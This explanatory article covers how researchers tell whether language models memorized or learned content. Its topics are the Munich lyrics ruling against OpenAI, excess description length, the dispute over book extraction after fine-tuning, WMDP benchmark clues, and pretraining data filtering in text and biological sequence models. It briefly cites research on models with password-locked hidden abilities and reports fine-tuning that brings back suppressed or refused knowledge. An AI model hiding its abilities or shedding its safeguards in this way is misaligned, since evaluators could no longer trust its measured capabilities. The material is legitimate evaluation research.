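GEMA's lawyers had asked the chatbot simple questions, such as what the lyrics of a named song were, with web search turned off. It reproduced large parts of five songs and shorter parts of the other four, often mixed with invented lines. OpenAI replied that the model generates new text from statistical patterns and does not store its training data. It also accused GEMA of provoking the outputs by testing prompts repeatedly and setting up some of the chatbots as experts on lyrics.

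OpenAI submitted a riddle to show that a user can provoke such text. It had 13 questions with one-word answers, which together formed lines from two of the songs. LG München I found that the riddle supported GEMA's case instead, because GEMA's questions were nothing like it. This seems right, because the riddle leads the model to each word in turn, whereas a question that names a song gives the model little beyond the title.

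The judges held that when the training data are known, comparing them with the output of simple prompts can prove memorization if the text is long enough. They found the lyrics too long and complex to have been reproduced by chance, and cited research on memorization rather than a test on songs the models had never seen. They rejected independent creation because the models had trained on the lyrics and reproduced them in response to simple prompts.

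Length is weaker evidence for some of the songs than for others. For "Männer", by Herbert Grönemeyer, the judges relied on a match of only 15 words, four of which are the title, repeated at the start of each line. But even if a model that had never seen the song could guess each of the other 11 words with a probability of one in four, it would get them all right only about once in 4 million tries. The conclusion therefore looks safe even here, though it would be less safe for a shorter or more conventional lyric. Asking for the lyrics of songs released after the training cutoff would have provided a control.

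The judges found that the models had memorized the lyrics. They held that the models themselves therefore contain copies, and compared this to storing music as an MP3 file. They also held OpenAI responsible for the outputs, because the prompts had not dictated the content. Responsibility can shift to a user who provokes an output, so the wording of the prompt affects who is liable as well as the strength of the evidence.

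OpenAI also argued that an injunction would be disproportionate, partly because the lyrics were already free to read online. The judges answered that using a work without consent is not lawful just because someone else already has. Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann raise a similar objection to near access-freeness. The ruling is not final, and the case is pending at Munich's higher regional court, according to *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*, an entry in a law firm's case tracker.

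In another case that GEMA brought, the same court ordered the music generator Suno on July 31, 2026, to stop copying five pieces of music and the chorus of a sixth to train its model in the United States (LG München I, 2026). According to The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026), the judges held that the model copies the songs because users can get the originals out of it, which contradicts a UK ruling in Getty's case against Stability AI. Inferring copying from a model's output is probably riskier for music, because a model is more likely to produce a short run of notes by chance than a verse of lyrics.

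## Eliciting what earlier training stored, or teaching something new

A model that memorized a novel in pretraining may still refuse to recite it, because its developer trained it to refuse. If someone then fine-tunes the model on other text and it starts reciting the novel, the fine-tuning has elicited, or brought out, text the model had already stored. If the model had not stored the text before, the fine-tuning has taught the model that text. The same distinction applies to skills and to knowledge of a subject.

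Comparing scores before and after fine-tuning doesn't show whether it elicited stored knowledge or taught something new. Suppose two models each get 25 of 100 four-option biology questions right before fine-tuning, about what blind guessing gives, and 90 right afterwards. Both gain 65 points, but the first had already learned the biology, though its answers didn't show it, while the second had learned none before fine-tuning. *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues, 2025) trained language models of the first kind, with hidden abilities that a password reveals, to test which elicitation methods work.

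The difference matters for safety because it affects who could gain the ability. In *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) point out that people with few resources may be able to bring out an existing ability with little data and computing power. Someone who has to teach the ability faces a higher and more predictable barrier. The remedy also differs. A developer can prevent teaching by keeping the material out of the fine-tuning data, but that doesn't help if the base model already has the ability, since another dataset might bring it out just as well.

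### Counting what the training data supplied

Donoway and colleagues propose to measure how much information fine-tuning had to supply. They start from the model's loss on a correct answer, the same loss that membership tests use, but take logarithms in base 2 so that the unit is the bit. The loss is 2 bits for an answer with a probability of one quarter, 1 bit for a probability of one half, and 0.2 bits for a probability of 87 percent.

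The evaluator goes through the fine-tuning examples in order. At each one, the evaluator records the model's surprise at the answer before the model learns from it, then lets it learn, and adds up all these costs. Training may continue with further passes over the same data, but those add nothing to the sum. At the end, the evaluator measures the finished model's average surprise on held-out examples, multiplies it by the number of training examples, and subtracts:

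$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} -\log_2 p_{i-1}(y_i \mid x_i) \;-\; n \cdot L_{\text{test}}$$

Here $p_{i-1}$ is the model after training on $i-1$ examples, $y_i$ is the correct answer to question $x_i$, and $L_{\text{test}}$ is the final model's average log loss on new answers. The result is the excess description length (EDL).

The name comes from data compression. Suppose Alice and Bob have identical copies of a model and the same list of questions, but only Alice has the answers. She sends the answers one at a time in a code based on the model's current predictions, so an answer with high predicted probability takes few bits. Both copies train on each answer as it arrives, so Bob ends up with the fine-tuned model without Alice sending any weights. The sum in the formula is the length of her message. The part subtracted is the number of bits needed to send as many new answers using the finished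 model. The difference is the information in the answers that the model learned and can use on new questions.

In a hypothetical case, both biology models start at 2 bits per answer and end at 0.2. The first model's surprisal is 2.0, 1.2 and 0.6 bits on the first three answers, then stays at 0.2. Over 100 examples this adds up to 23.2 bits. The finished model would need 100 × 0.2 = 20 bits for 100 new answers, so the EDL is 3.2 bits. The second model's surprisal falls by only 0.018 bits with each example, reaching 0.2 after 100 examples. Its total is 110.9 bits, and subtracting the same 20 bits gives an EDL of 90.9 bits.

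The number of examples changes the picture, as the table shows.

| Training examples | First model, total EDL | First model, per example | Second model, total EDL | Second model, per example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.2 bits | 0.32 | 1.0 bits | 0.10 |
| 100 | 3.2 bits | 0.03 | 90.9 bits | 0.91 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 bits | 0.003 | 90.9 bits | 0.09 |

With 10 examples, the second model has the lower EDL, because it has hardly learned anything yet. An evaluator who stopped there would label the two cases the wrong way round. Donoway and colleagues therefore look at how the EDL per example changes as the dataset grows. This figure falls from the start when fine-tuning elicits an ability, but it can rise first when fine-tuning teaches one, because the model needs many examples before they start to help with new questions. If a task consists of 50 separate facts and each example covers one of them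 at random, it takes about 225 examples on average to cover them all.

### What a low number can mean

Suppose someone assigns the answers to the 100 questions at random. Each answer takes about 2 bits to encode, because the earlier ones don't help predict it. Encoding new random answers with the finished model also takes 2 bits each, so the EDL is 200 − 200 = 0. The model may memorize all 100 answers in later passes, but this doesn't make new ones easier to predict. If memorizing makes the model overconfident on new questions, the EDL is negative. Shuffling the answers and repeating the measurement is therefore a useful check. A clearly positive result would suggest a mistake, such as training examples that also appear in the test set.

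For the same reason, EDL barely detects the leaks a hospital worries about. Mr Lindner's surname is close to a random label, since learning it doesn't help the model predict the next patient's name. Memorizing every surname in the letters would therefore add almost nothing to the model's EDL. Counterfactual memorization is the right measure for whether a model memorized a particular record, while EDL suits abilities that carry over to new cases, such as answering questions about pathogens.

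A low EDL can mean that the model already had the ability or that it learned nothing, and the improvement in its score helps tell these apart. But a low EDL with a large improvement still doesn't prove elicitation, because EDL measures how much information the data supplied, and a simple new rule needs very little. For example, if the correct answer to every question were "C", the loss would collapse after a handful of examples, although no earlier training had taught the model that rule. Elicitation is a much safer inference for a complicated ability like multiplication, which can't be described in a few bits.

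So few bits can be enough because the examples may only have to show the model which of its abilities to use. Donoway and colleagues use the question "What is 2 + 2?", which could reasonably be answered with "4", "2 × 2" or "a simple addition problem". One example is enough to show which kind of answer the test requires, even if that example contains no arithmetic.

The measure has practical weaknesses too. It depends on the training procedure, so a different learning rate can give a different EDL for the same model and data. Examples can also teach the model to write "The answer is C" instead of "C", which has nothing to do with biology, so the evaluator should count only the loss on the answer itself. EDL can easily miss rare abilities. If fine-tuning saves 1 bit per answer on 1 percent of the test questions, the average loss falls by only 0.01 bits, so an evaluator worried about one dangerous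 topic should measure EDL on questions about that topic. Donoway and colleagues developed the theory for fine-tuning on examples with known answers, and it would need more work to cover reinforcement learning, which many developers also use after pretraining.

### Experiments on eliciting and teaching

The best test of the idea uses an ability whose origin is known. In a companion study summarized by Donoway and colleagues, the researchers first taught models to multiply using ordinary symbols, then measured how much information the models needed to learn a related task. The earlier training reduced that amount by a factor of roughly 10 to 100, and the pattern changed from one characteristic of teaching to one characteristic of eliciting. Because the researchers had taught the first skill themselves, this is fairly direct evidence that EDL depends on what a model has already learned.

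The experiments covered arithmetic and reasoning tasks, with models of 1 to 14 billion weights from the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and TinyStories families. Shuffling the labels brought EDL close to zero, as the theory predicts. *Bits That Count* (2026) also reports results for reading comprehension, science questions and instruction following. When the model already had an ability, a single example was often enough to bring out much of its best performance. Teaching a model a new ability to a comparable level took orders of magnitude more information.

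Other evidence comes from experiments that limit how much of the model can change. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) reports that training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights closed up to half of the gap between the pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Closing 95 percent of the gap took thousands to tens of thousands of weights.

If each weight is a 32-bit number, 100 weights can hold at most 3,200 bits, or 400 characters of plain text. It is hard to see how a new skill would fit into that, so the model must already have had most of what it needed. But 10,000 weights could hold 40,000 characters, or roughly 20 pages. The 95 percent figure therefore leaves more room for teaching, although the weights probably store much less than their theoretical limit.

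Donoway and colleagues also report how much information LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, can absorb before it falls behind full fine-tuning. The limit was about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per trained weight when fine-tuning elicited an ability, and above 1 bit when it taught one. They don't yet have a theoretical explanation for these values, so it would be risky to use them to decide whether fine-tuning elicited or taught an unfamiliar ability.

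### Eighty-one copyrighted books

Researchers began arguing about a case of this kind in 2026, and the argument has legal consequences. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, first posted in March, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three large models (DeepSeek V3.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o) to write passages of prose from plot summaries. They tested the models with summaries of passages from 81 copyrighted books that were not in the fine-tuning data. For 30 of the books, they had fine-tuned the models on other works by the same author, and for the other 51, by 32 authors, only on novels by Haruki Murakami.

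They report that the models reproduced up to 85 to 90 percent of a book, with unbroken runs of more than 460 words. The averages were about 35 percent for tests within one author's work and 49 percent for tests across authors. They believe the models stored the books in pretraining and fine-tuning reactivated the text.

The percentages come from a measure called book memorization coverage, which differs from the coverage that Cooper and colleagues calculated from probabilities. Liu and colleagues split each book into passages of a few hundred words and had the model write 100 versions of each from its summary. They marked every run of five or more words in the book that also appeared in these outputs, after removing runs of five words that were already in the prompt. Coverage is the share of the book's words they marked.

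The fine-tuning data didn't include these books, so if a model fine-tuned on Murakami produces a long passage of *The Handmaid's Tale*, the wording must have come from somewhere other than fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on randomly paired authors or on public-domain books brought out comparable amounts of text, so the effect wasn't specific to Murakami. Coverage was much lower after fine-tuning on synthetic stories, which shows that practice at expanding summaries doesn't produce the full effect unless it uses real books.

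The clearest evidence of elicitation comes from Llama 3.1 405B, because Liu and colleagues could test it at three stages. The pretrained model reached a coverage of 92 percent, with runs of up to 2,680 words. Instruction tuning cut coverage to 10.5–24.5 percent, and fine-tuning raised it again to 49.7–80.3 percent. An evaluator who compared only the last two stages would have credited fine-tuning with a large amount of text that the model had already learned in pretraining.

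### Cooper's objections

In *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, published in September, Cooper (2026) argues that the coverage figures are not valid evidence of memorization. Cooper, who led the book studies described earlier, wrote the critique after current and prospective plaintiffs asked about citing the paper in copyright lawsuits.

The first objection is that five words are too few. Researchers normally require about 50 tokens, or roughly 37 words, so that a match is very unlikely to be a coincidence. A match can even have fewer than five words, because the software counts "don't" as two. One match also marks every place in the book where the phrase occurs.

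Pooling 100 outputs makes coincidences much more likely. If a model that has never seen a book has a 1 percent chance of writing a particular five-word phrase when it expands the summary, it has a 63 percent chance of writing the phrase at least once in 100 attempts. If it guesses the words of a 37-word run equally well, its chance of writing the whole run at least once in 100 attempts is less than one in a trillion.

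This worry has empirical support. In 24 of the 243 combinations of book and model, coverage was between 20 and 51 percent, although no single output reproduced more than 20 words in a row from the passage it was meant to expand.

Cooper's second objection is that the summaries may reveal the original text. They are about half as long as the original passages and follow the same order. Suppose a novel contains the words "the old doctor walked slowly back to the empty house". The summary might read "the doctor, an old man, walks slowly back to a house that is now empty". A model that can imitate the usual style of novels could easily produce the original ten words from this summary. Removing shared runs of five words from the count wouldn't exclude this match, because the summary and the original share at most three words in a row.

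The third objection is that Liu and colleagues never ran the procedure on books the models hadn't seen. Their control with synthetic stories changed the fine-tuning data but tested the same books, which had probably been in the earlier training data. The control therefore can't show how high coverage would be for a book that no model had memorized.

Cooper also points to the results of that control for *The Handmaid's Tale*, by Margaret Atwood:

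| Model | Coverage | Longest run in one output |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o before fine-tuning | 6.3% | 18 words |
| GPT-4o after synthetic stories | 19.4% | 18 words |
| DeepSeek V3.1 after synthetic stories | 20.3% | 90 words |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro after synthetic stories | 28.2% | 64 words |

Cooper quotes the paper as calling this "near-zero extraction", and objects that 19.4 percent can't be close to zero in a control and also count as a fifth of the book in the main results. The first two rows support this objection. GPT-4o's coverage tripled while its longest run stayed the same, as one would expect if fine-tuning had mainly made its prose more like a novel's. But the other two models produced runs of 64 and 90 words, which are very unlikely to have arisen by chance. Fine-tuning on synthetic stories seems to have brought out some memorized text from those models, so their coverage can't serve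 as a false positive rate either.

### What both sides accept

Cooper accepts that the long runs are genuine extraction. No model could assemble 200 consecutive words of a book from a 100-word summary, and the longest runs exceed 400 words. Cooper also thinks it very plausible that fine-tuning could reveal huge amounts of undiscovered memorization in leading models. In earlier work, Cooper's co-authors fine-tuned ChatGPT and obtained pieces of *New York Times* articles. The disagreement is about how much of each book the models memorized, which can't be determined from the long runs alone.

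It also matters for Liu and colleagues' suggestion that the output could substitute for the original books and so harm their market. Cooper replies that the output for a book with high coverage is fragments mixed with other text, and that someone would need the book to write the summaries and put the pieces in order. Cooper estimates that producing the GPT-4o outputs cost at least $11,500, or about $140 a book. This seems a decisive objection to treating coverage as a measure of substitution. The objection is weaker for a run of several hundred words, which a reader could use without sorting.

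### The revised paper

Liu and colleagues posted a revised version in November 2026 that bears on several of these objections. To estimate how much coverage arises by chance, they compared unrelated books with each other and found a coverage of 0.9 percent. The average rose to 11.1 percent when they compared a book with a fine-tuned model's outputs for an unrelated book. They conclude that their averages of 35 and 49 percent reflect memorization.

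The 11.1 percent is useful, but it is probably too low an estimate of how much a model would match without memorization. The outputs came from summaries of a different book, so nothing prompted the model to include the right characters, objects or events. A model given a summary of the right book should match more phrases even if it has memorized nothing. This control measures how often two pieces of fiction share ordinary wording, but it doesn't account for matches that may come from information in the summary.

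In the revised version, Liu and colleagues approach that leak in another way, by measuring how much each summary shared with its passage in word sequences, vocabulary, names and overall meaning. Over 73,170 pairs of passages and models, none of these measures had a correlation above 0.09 with the longest run the model reproduced. This is good evidence that the summaries don't explain the long runs. It provides little evidence about the short ones, because the researchers correlated overlap with the longest run and not with coverage. A summary could add dozens of five-word matches without changing the longest run.

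Some of their other results are harder to explain by leakage. Models often reproduced text from a different part of the book than the one summarized, and a summary of one part can hardly supply the wording of another. Such text accounted for 39.9 percent of GPT-4o's runs of more than 20 words, 21.1 percent of Gemini's and 14.3 percent of DeepSeek's. Coverage was also higher for popular books, with a rank correlation of 0.70 between coverage and the number of Goodreads ratings. If leakage were the main cause, obscure books should have scored about as well, since they had the same kind of summary. Popular novels may use more conventional phrases, though, which would make their wording easier to guess.

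The three models' coverage of each book was very similar, with correlations of at least 0.90, and they tended to reproduce the same words. Liu and colleagues attribute this to shared training data. The agreement is weaker evidence for that than it seems, because all three models worked from the same summaries, and a phrase that one model can predict from a summary is probably easy for the others to predict too.

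Liu and colleagues searched two very large collections of web text for the source of the longest runs. Even when they ignored capitals and punctuation, about 13 percent of the runs longer than 150 words appeared in neither. They take this as a sign that at least some of the models trained on complete books, and they found 80 of the 81 titles in one of two pirated collections. The web collections don't cover the whole internet, so a model could have learned a passage from a page they lack, but in either case the text came from earlier training.

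### The experiment that would decide it

Both sides could settle most of the dispute by running the whole procedure on books published after the models' training data ended. The researchers would keep the same fine-tuning data, type of summary and rules for counting matches. As in the earlier book studies, they would pair each tested book with a newer one, by the same author where possible. Coverage of the newer books would show how much coverage comes from common phrases and the summaries combined.

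If the older books averaged 49 percent and the newer ones 15 percent, the models would have memorized a large part of what the measure counts, and the published figures would be too high but broadly informative. If the newer books averaged 42 percent instead, most of the coverage would be what any fluent model writes from a detailed summary.

The researchers should report both averages for several minimum lengths, such as 5, 10, 20 and 37 words. They could then use the results to choose the minimum instead of arguing about it, because the shortest length at which the newer books score close to zero is long enough. Cooper allows that short matches can support a claim about memorization if they are calibrated against a suitable control. The measure may well prove useless at five words but might already work at ten.

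Researchers would first have to remove older quotations from the newer books, since even *Sunrise on the Reaping* repeats Poe. They would also need enough newer books that one with unusually predictable prose didn't determine the result. For GPT-4o and Gemini, they would have to rely on the developers' stated cutoff dates. With an open model whose training data is public, they could search the data for the text, although the result might not carry over to larger commercial models.

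## Tests of dangerous knowledge and models that never saw the material

In tests of dangerous knowledge, the model usually picks one of four answers, so these tests can't rely on the length of a match the way tests on novels do. A correct answer looks the same whether the model knew the biology, worked it out, guessed, or picked up a clue in the wording.

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced a widely used test, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), in *The WMDP Benchmark*. It has several thousand four-option questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Publishing questions about how to build a weapon would be dangerous, so experts wrote questions about knowledge that leads up to the dangerous knowledge, is closely related to it or is a component of it. Li, Pan and colleagues argue that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help with misuse. A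 high score doesn't show that a model is dangerous, because the model may be unable to put the facts together.

### Correcting for guessing

Suppose a model knows a share $K$ of the answers and guesses blindly on the rest. With four options, its expected score is

$$S = K + \frac{1-K}{4}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad K = \frac{S - 0.25}{0.75}$$

In *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a model with 6.9 billion weights got 52.8 percent of WMDP's 1,273 biology questions right. The formula gives (0.528 − 0.25) / 0.75, or about 0.37. On this reading, the model knew about 472 answers and guessed the other 801, getting about 200 right by luck.

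The correction treats every answer as either known or guessed at random. A model that could rule out exactly two of the four options on every question would score 50 percent, and the correction would count a third of the answers as known. It also counts answers chosen from clues as known. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46 percent, which the correction converts to 28 percent known, although the rule involves no biology.

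### Answering without seeing the question

To measure how much such clues help, O'Brien and colleagues gave three models the four answer options without the question. Llama 3.3 70B scored 54.7 percent, Llama 4 Scout 51.4 percent and OLMo 2 32B 50.1 percent. Llama 3.3 did slightly better without the questions than the 6.9-billion-weight model did with them. Llama 3.3 is unlikely to have memorized the answers, since its reported training cutoff was three months before WMDP came out.

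All three models were right on the same 405 questions, about 32 percent of the total. Three models guessing at random would all be right on about 20. The researchers removed the 405 and called the remaining 868 the robust subset. Based on their figures, the three models scored 33.5, 28.7 and 26.8 percent on this subset without seeing the questions. These scores are much closer to chance, though partly because removing questions a model got right automatically lowers its score.

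Other benchmarks share this problem with WMDP. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) reports that even a small classifier trained only on the answer options can find many of the right answers on several popular benchmarks.

A model can sometimes use sound reasoning to answer correctly without seeing the question. *BenchMarker* (2026) gives an example with four options: Styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model might pick the soda can because it is the only drink. It might also notice that the other three don't degrade, infer that the question is about recycling, and choose the can on that basis. To separate the two cases, the researchers ask models to guess the missing question too. They flag an item as flawed only if the models find the right answer but reconstruct the wrong question.

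*Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) reports that models score higher from the options alone than they did in earlier work. A subset cleaned with three older models may therefore still contain clues that a newer model can use, so an evaluator should repeat the options-only test on the model under study.

Another approach, the cloze test, leaves the answer options out of the prompt. The evaluator computes the probability the model gives to each of the four answers, adjusts for length, and takes the highest as the model's choice. O'Brien and colleagues could use 1,076 of the questions this way, after excluding those that only make sense with the options shown, such as ones with "Both A and C" as an answer. The format greatly affects the score. Llama 3.1 8B scored 72.4 percent on the full set, 64.6 percent on the robust subset and 46.3 percent on the cloze test.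 Correcting for guessing lowers these scores to 63, 53 and 28 percent, and it's hard to say which of them measures what the model knows.

### Two models, one trained without the documents

None of these corrections shows where the knowledge came from. To find out, O'Brien and colleagues pretrained several models from scratch, with the same design and 550 billion tokens of text each. They trained one on all the documents. For the "strong filter" model, they dropped every document that contained at least two terms from a list of about 6,000, or 8 to 9 percent of the documents. For the "weak filter" model, they put back some of the dropped documents in the last stage of pretraining, after a classifier had labeled them harmless.

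| Model | All 1,273 questions | The 405 removed questions | Robust subset | Cloze test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% | 36.3% |
| Strong filter | 39.9% | 49.1% | 34.7% | 24.4% |
| Weak filter | 41.2% | 56.8% | 33.9% | 26.8% |

Chance is 25 percent in every column. On the cloze test, the filtered models score at about chance, so the unfiltered model's whole margin above chance seems to depend on the documents that were filtered out. On the robust subset, the unfiltered model scores 18.2 points above chance and the strong-filter model 9.7, so filtering removed only about half of the apparent knowledge.

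The other half could come from ordinary biology, documents that the filter missed, or clues that remain in the options. The 34.7 percent is almost exactly what Llama 3.3 scored on these questions without reading them, so clues could explain all of that half. They may not, because a much smaller model may be unable to use the same clues.

The gap between the unfiltered and strong-filter models is 24 points on the 405 removed questions, much larger than on the robust subset. If those questions could be answered only through clues such as which option is longest, the gap should be small, because such clues should help both models equally. Some of the questions are probably easy for anyone who knows the subject, or have options that give away the answer only to a reader who knows some virology. Removing them makes the test cleaner but also discards some questions that measure real knowledge.

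The filtered models might also have done worse because the filter had removed practice with multiple-choice questions. To check, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the unfiltered and weak-filter models on nearly 99,000 general exam questions. Both gained about 2 points on the robust subset, and the gap between them stayed the same. Filtering barely reduced general knowledge. On the broad MMLU exam, the unfiltered model scored 44.9 percent and the strong-filter model 43.2 percent.

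This experiment is as close to a true counterfactual as the field has for dangerous knowledge, but it measures the effect of a whole topic and can't show which documents mattered. The list of 6,000 terms also matches a lot of harmless medical text. Each version was trained only once, so some of the difference between any two models may be due to chance.

If a developer releases a single model that scores 43 percent on the robust subset, an evaluator can't tell how much of the 18 points above chance comes from training on the dangerous material and how much the model would have scored without it. The evaluator also can't assume that the split found for one pair of models holds for a model trained on different data. Few developers are likely to train a second model without the material to find out. A computing contract worth $476,000 covered the pretraining runs for *Deep Ignorance*, and those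 models were small by current standards.

### How much later training closes the gap

The pair also helps show whether fine-tuning elicits knowledge or teaches it. O'Brien and colleagues took the unfiltered model and suppressed its dangerous knowledge with circuit breaking, a method that scrambles how a trained model processes chosen topics. They then fine-tuned it on ordinary Wikipedia text. The knowledge quickly came back, although the text was unrelated to it. The same fine-tuning didn't change the filtered models' scores. This is strong evidence that the unfiltered model still had the knowledge after circuit breaking and that the filtered models didn't have it.

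They also fine-tuned the models on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific papers, and describe the filtered models as substantially resistant for the whole run. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, describe the same result as the amount of training needed to recover the lost performance, and estimate that this training would cost less than $100. It is much more training than the few hundred steps that undo most other safeguards, but only about 0.06 percent of pretraining. The fine-tuning data included papers that the question writers had worked from, so someone with less suitable text would presumably need more of it.

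*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) supports the finding that filtering removes knowledge, but makes the relearning figures harder to interpret. Rathi and Radford used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models with up to 1.8 billion weights. The filtered models scored around chance on two medical exams and kept their other abilities. Filtering had a larger effect on larger models. When individual medical tokens were removed, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one 7,000th of the computing power. When whole documents were removed, the 7,000th became about one 30th.

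Any filtered model may still have seen some of the material, because a document filter can miss fragments inside the documents it keeps. GPT-2's developers trained it on English pages, but it learned some basic French from occasional French phrases in them.

*DETER* (2026) reports a much faster recovery, also with medical text. A filtered model with about 1 billion weights matched its unfiltered counterpart after training on roughly 100,000 tokens of medical papers. That is about as much text as a single book, far too little to contain the medical content of a pretraining corpus. The recovery was probably so fast because the researchers measured how well the models predicted medical papers, and much of that depends on learning how such papers are written. *Deep Ignorance* tested answers to questions, which require more than a grasp of style. The models also differed in size and subject, so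 the two figures aren't directly comparable.

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, retested the *Deep Ignorance* models and found that relearning speed also depends on properties unrelated to what a model has learned. Slow relearning is therefore weak evidence of missing knowledge. The gap in scores before any fine-tuning is better evidence, and their result does not affect it.

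### Models of DNA and protein

Filtering is harder to evaluate in biological sequence models, which learn from DNA or protein sequences instead of text. All living things share the genetic code, and viruses depend on their hosts' cells, so a model might learn something about viruses from non-viral sequences. The developers of Evo 2, a DNA model, trained it without the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this exclusion worked.

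One of their tests used published laboratory measurements of how mutations change viral proteins. Evo 2 had to rank the mutations by effect, and its score was the rank correlation with the measurements, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match. When the ranking was based on the probabilities Evo 2 gave to the mutated sequences, it scored 0.034, so it seemed almost unable to predict these effects.

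The researchers then used a linear probe, a formula that predicts a measurement from a weighted sum of the model's internal values. They chose the weights using 5,600 mutations with known results and tested the probe on about 148,500 others. The score rose to 0.159, similar to that of ESM 2, a protein model whose training data included these viruses. Wei, Che and colleagues conclude that Evo 2 had already encoded the relevant knowledge despite the filtering.

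There are two other explanations. Evo 2 may have learned general facts about proteins from permitted data, such as which changes tend to break them, and applied them to viruses. Or the probe may have learned about the viruses from the 5,600 answers the evaluators supplied. The test mutations came from the same 14 sets of experiments as the training mutations, so a probe could learn which parts of a particular protein are sensitive and use that to do fairly well on the test.

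As a control, the researchers fitted the same kind of probe to Llama 3.1 8B, a language model that wasn't built for DNA. Evo 2's score was 52.8 percent higher, which puts Llama's at about 0.10. A model with no special training in biology therefore reached roughly two-thirds of Evo 2's score. In a second test, they fitted the probe on 37 influenza strains and tested it on 332. The best correlations with measured severity in mice were 0.46 for Evo 2 and about 0.26 for Llama.

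The part of the score left after subtracting Llama's comes from Evo 2, but it may not be knowledge about viruses. When the researchers fine-tuned Evo 2 on the missing kind of viral sequences, the probe's scores hardly changed, though they should have improved if the probe was reading out that knowledge. The comparison with ESM 2 is also uneven, because ESM 2 had no probe and so no help from the 5,600 answers. The probe's scores most plausibly reflect a mixture of inference and new learning by the probe. Fitting the probe on 13 of the 14 datasets and testing it on the remaining one would show how much of the score depends on having answers for the same protein.

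The distinction may matter less for misuse risk, since someone with the model and some laboratory results could also fit a probe. But the correlations are low, and Wei, Che and colleagues say the model's current abilities are limited and not easily exploited.

Evo 2 has no counterpart trained on unfiltered data. Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, also trained it further on viral data. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, from the research organization GovAI, describes the result as a partial recovery. As Maiwald and colleagues point out, nobody knows how well the model would have done without the filtering, so there is no way to say how complete the recovery was.

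Maiwald and colleagues trained matched pairs of protein models, one with viral proteins in its training data and one without. They used the ESM-2 design at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion weights. At the largest size, removing viral proteins lowered the average correlation on 31 viral mutation tests by 0.124 and left results on the non-viral tests unchanged.

Comparing the twins also measures how much a model can infer about viral proteins without training on them. From the smallest model to the largest, the viral score rose by 0.196 with viral data in training and by 0.071 without it. About 36 percent of the improvement therefore came without any viral proteins in training, although the uncertainty is wide (13 to 60 percent).

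In another experiment, they fine-tuned the largest model trained without viral proteins or their close relatives, using mutation results for non-viral proteins only. Its score on viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214. Neither stage of training included viral proteins, so the gain must have come almost entirely from general patterns. An evaluator who saw only the scores could easily mistake it for viral knowledge that the filter had missed and fine-tuning had brought out. The matching unfiltered model also improved and ended 0.091 above the filtered one, and that gap is a better estimate of what the viral data contributed.

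The averages combine very different results for different virus families. Retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, accounted for most of the loss and were the only family for which the researchers could be confident that filtering had lowered the mutation scores. Performance on two other families barely changed, possibly because the unfiltered model had learned little about them from the viral data. Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored nearly all of the lost performance for less than $80 of computing, even with the largest model. The researchers trained only one model per setting, and they caution that their tests measure how well a model predicts viral proteins, not how much harm someone could do with it.

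## Marginal risk and human uplift

Comparing a model trained on dangerous documents with one trained without them shows what the first model learned from those documents. It doesn't show whether the model makes anyone more able to cause harm, because the same facts may be available in textbooks or from another company's chatbot.

Marginal risk is the risk a model adds beyond that of the tools people already have. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) uses the term for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and compares them with closed models and other technologies. Uplift is how much better people do at a task with a model than with the resources they would otherwise use:

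$$\text{uplift} = \Pr[\text{success with the model and existing tools}] - \Pr[\text{success with existing tools}]$$

Marginal risk also depends on how many people try. Suppose ten people a year attempt something dangerous, each with a 1 percent chance of success. A new model raises that chance to 2 percent and leads ten more people to try. The expected number of successes rises from 0.1 to 0.4 a year, whereas the higher success rate alone would have raised it to 0.2. Uplift studies measure the success rates and leave out the extra attempts.

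Whether training added something to a model and whether the model adds anything to what people already have are questions that can have opposite answers. In the invented example below, one developer fine-tunes a model on a public laboratory handbook. Another fine-tunes a model on harmless conversations, which happen to stop it from refusing questions about pathogens.

| | Handbook | Harmless conversations |
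|---|---|---|
| Model's score before fine-tuning | 40% | 0% |
| Model's score after fine-tuning | 90% | 70% |
| Novices with the web only | 85% | 20% |
| Novices with the web and the fine-tuned model | 86% | 60% |

The first model learned a lot from the handbook, but its uplift is only 1 point because novices could already find the handbook. The second model's uplift is 40 points, even though the conversations added no biology and only brought out what it had already learned. A developer who checked only what the fine-tuning data added would worry more about the first model, although the second helps novices far more.

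The comparison with existing tools matters much less in copyright, as the Munich ruling on song lyrics showed.

### Baselines in company frameworks

The large developers define dangerous capability partly by uplift, but they measure it from different baselines. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) places a model at its "High" threshold for biology if the model gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, "relative to unlimited access to baseline of tools available in 2021". As far as the public record shows, this version is still current, and OpenAI (2026) described the framework in May as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

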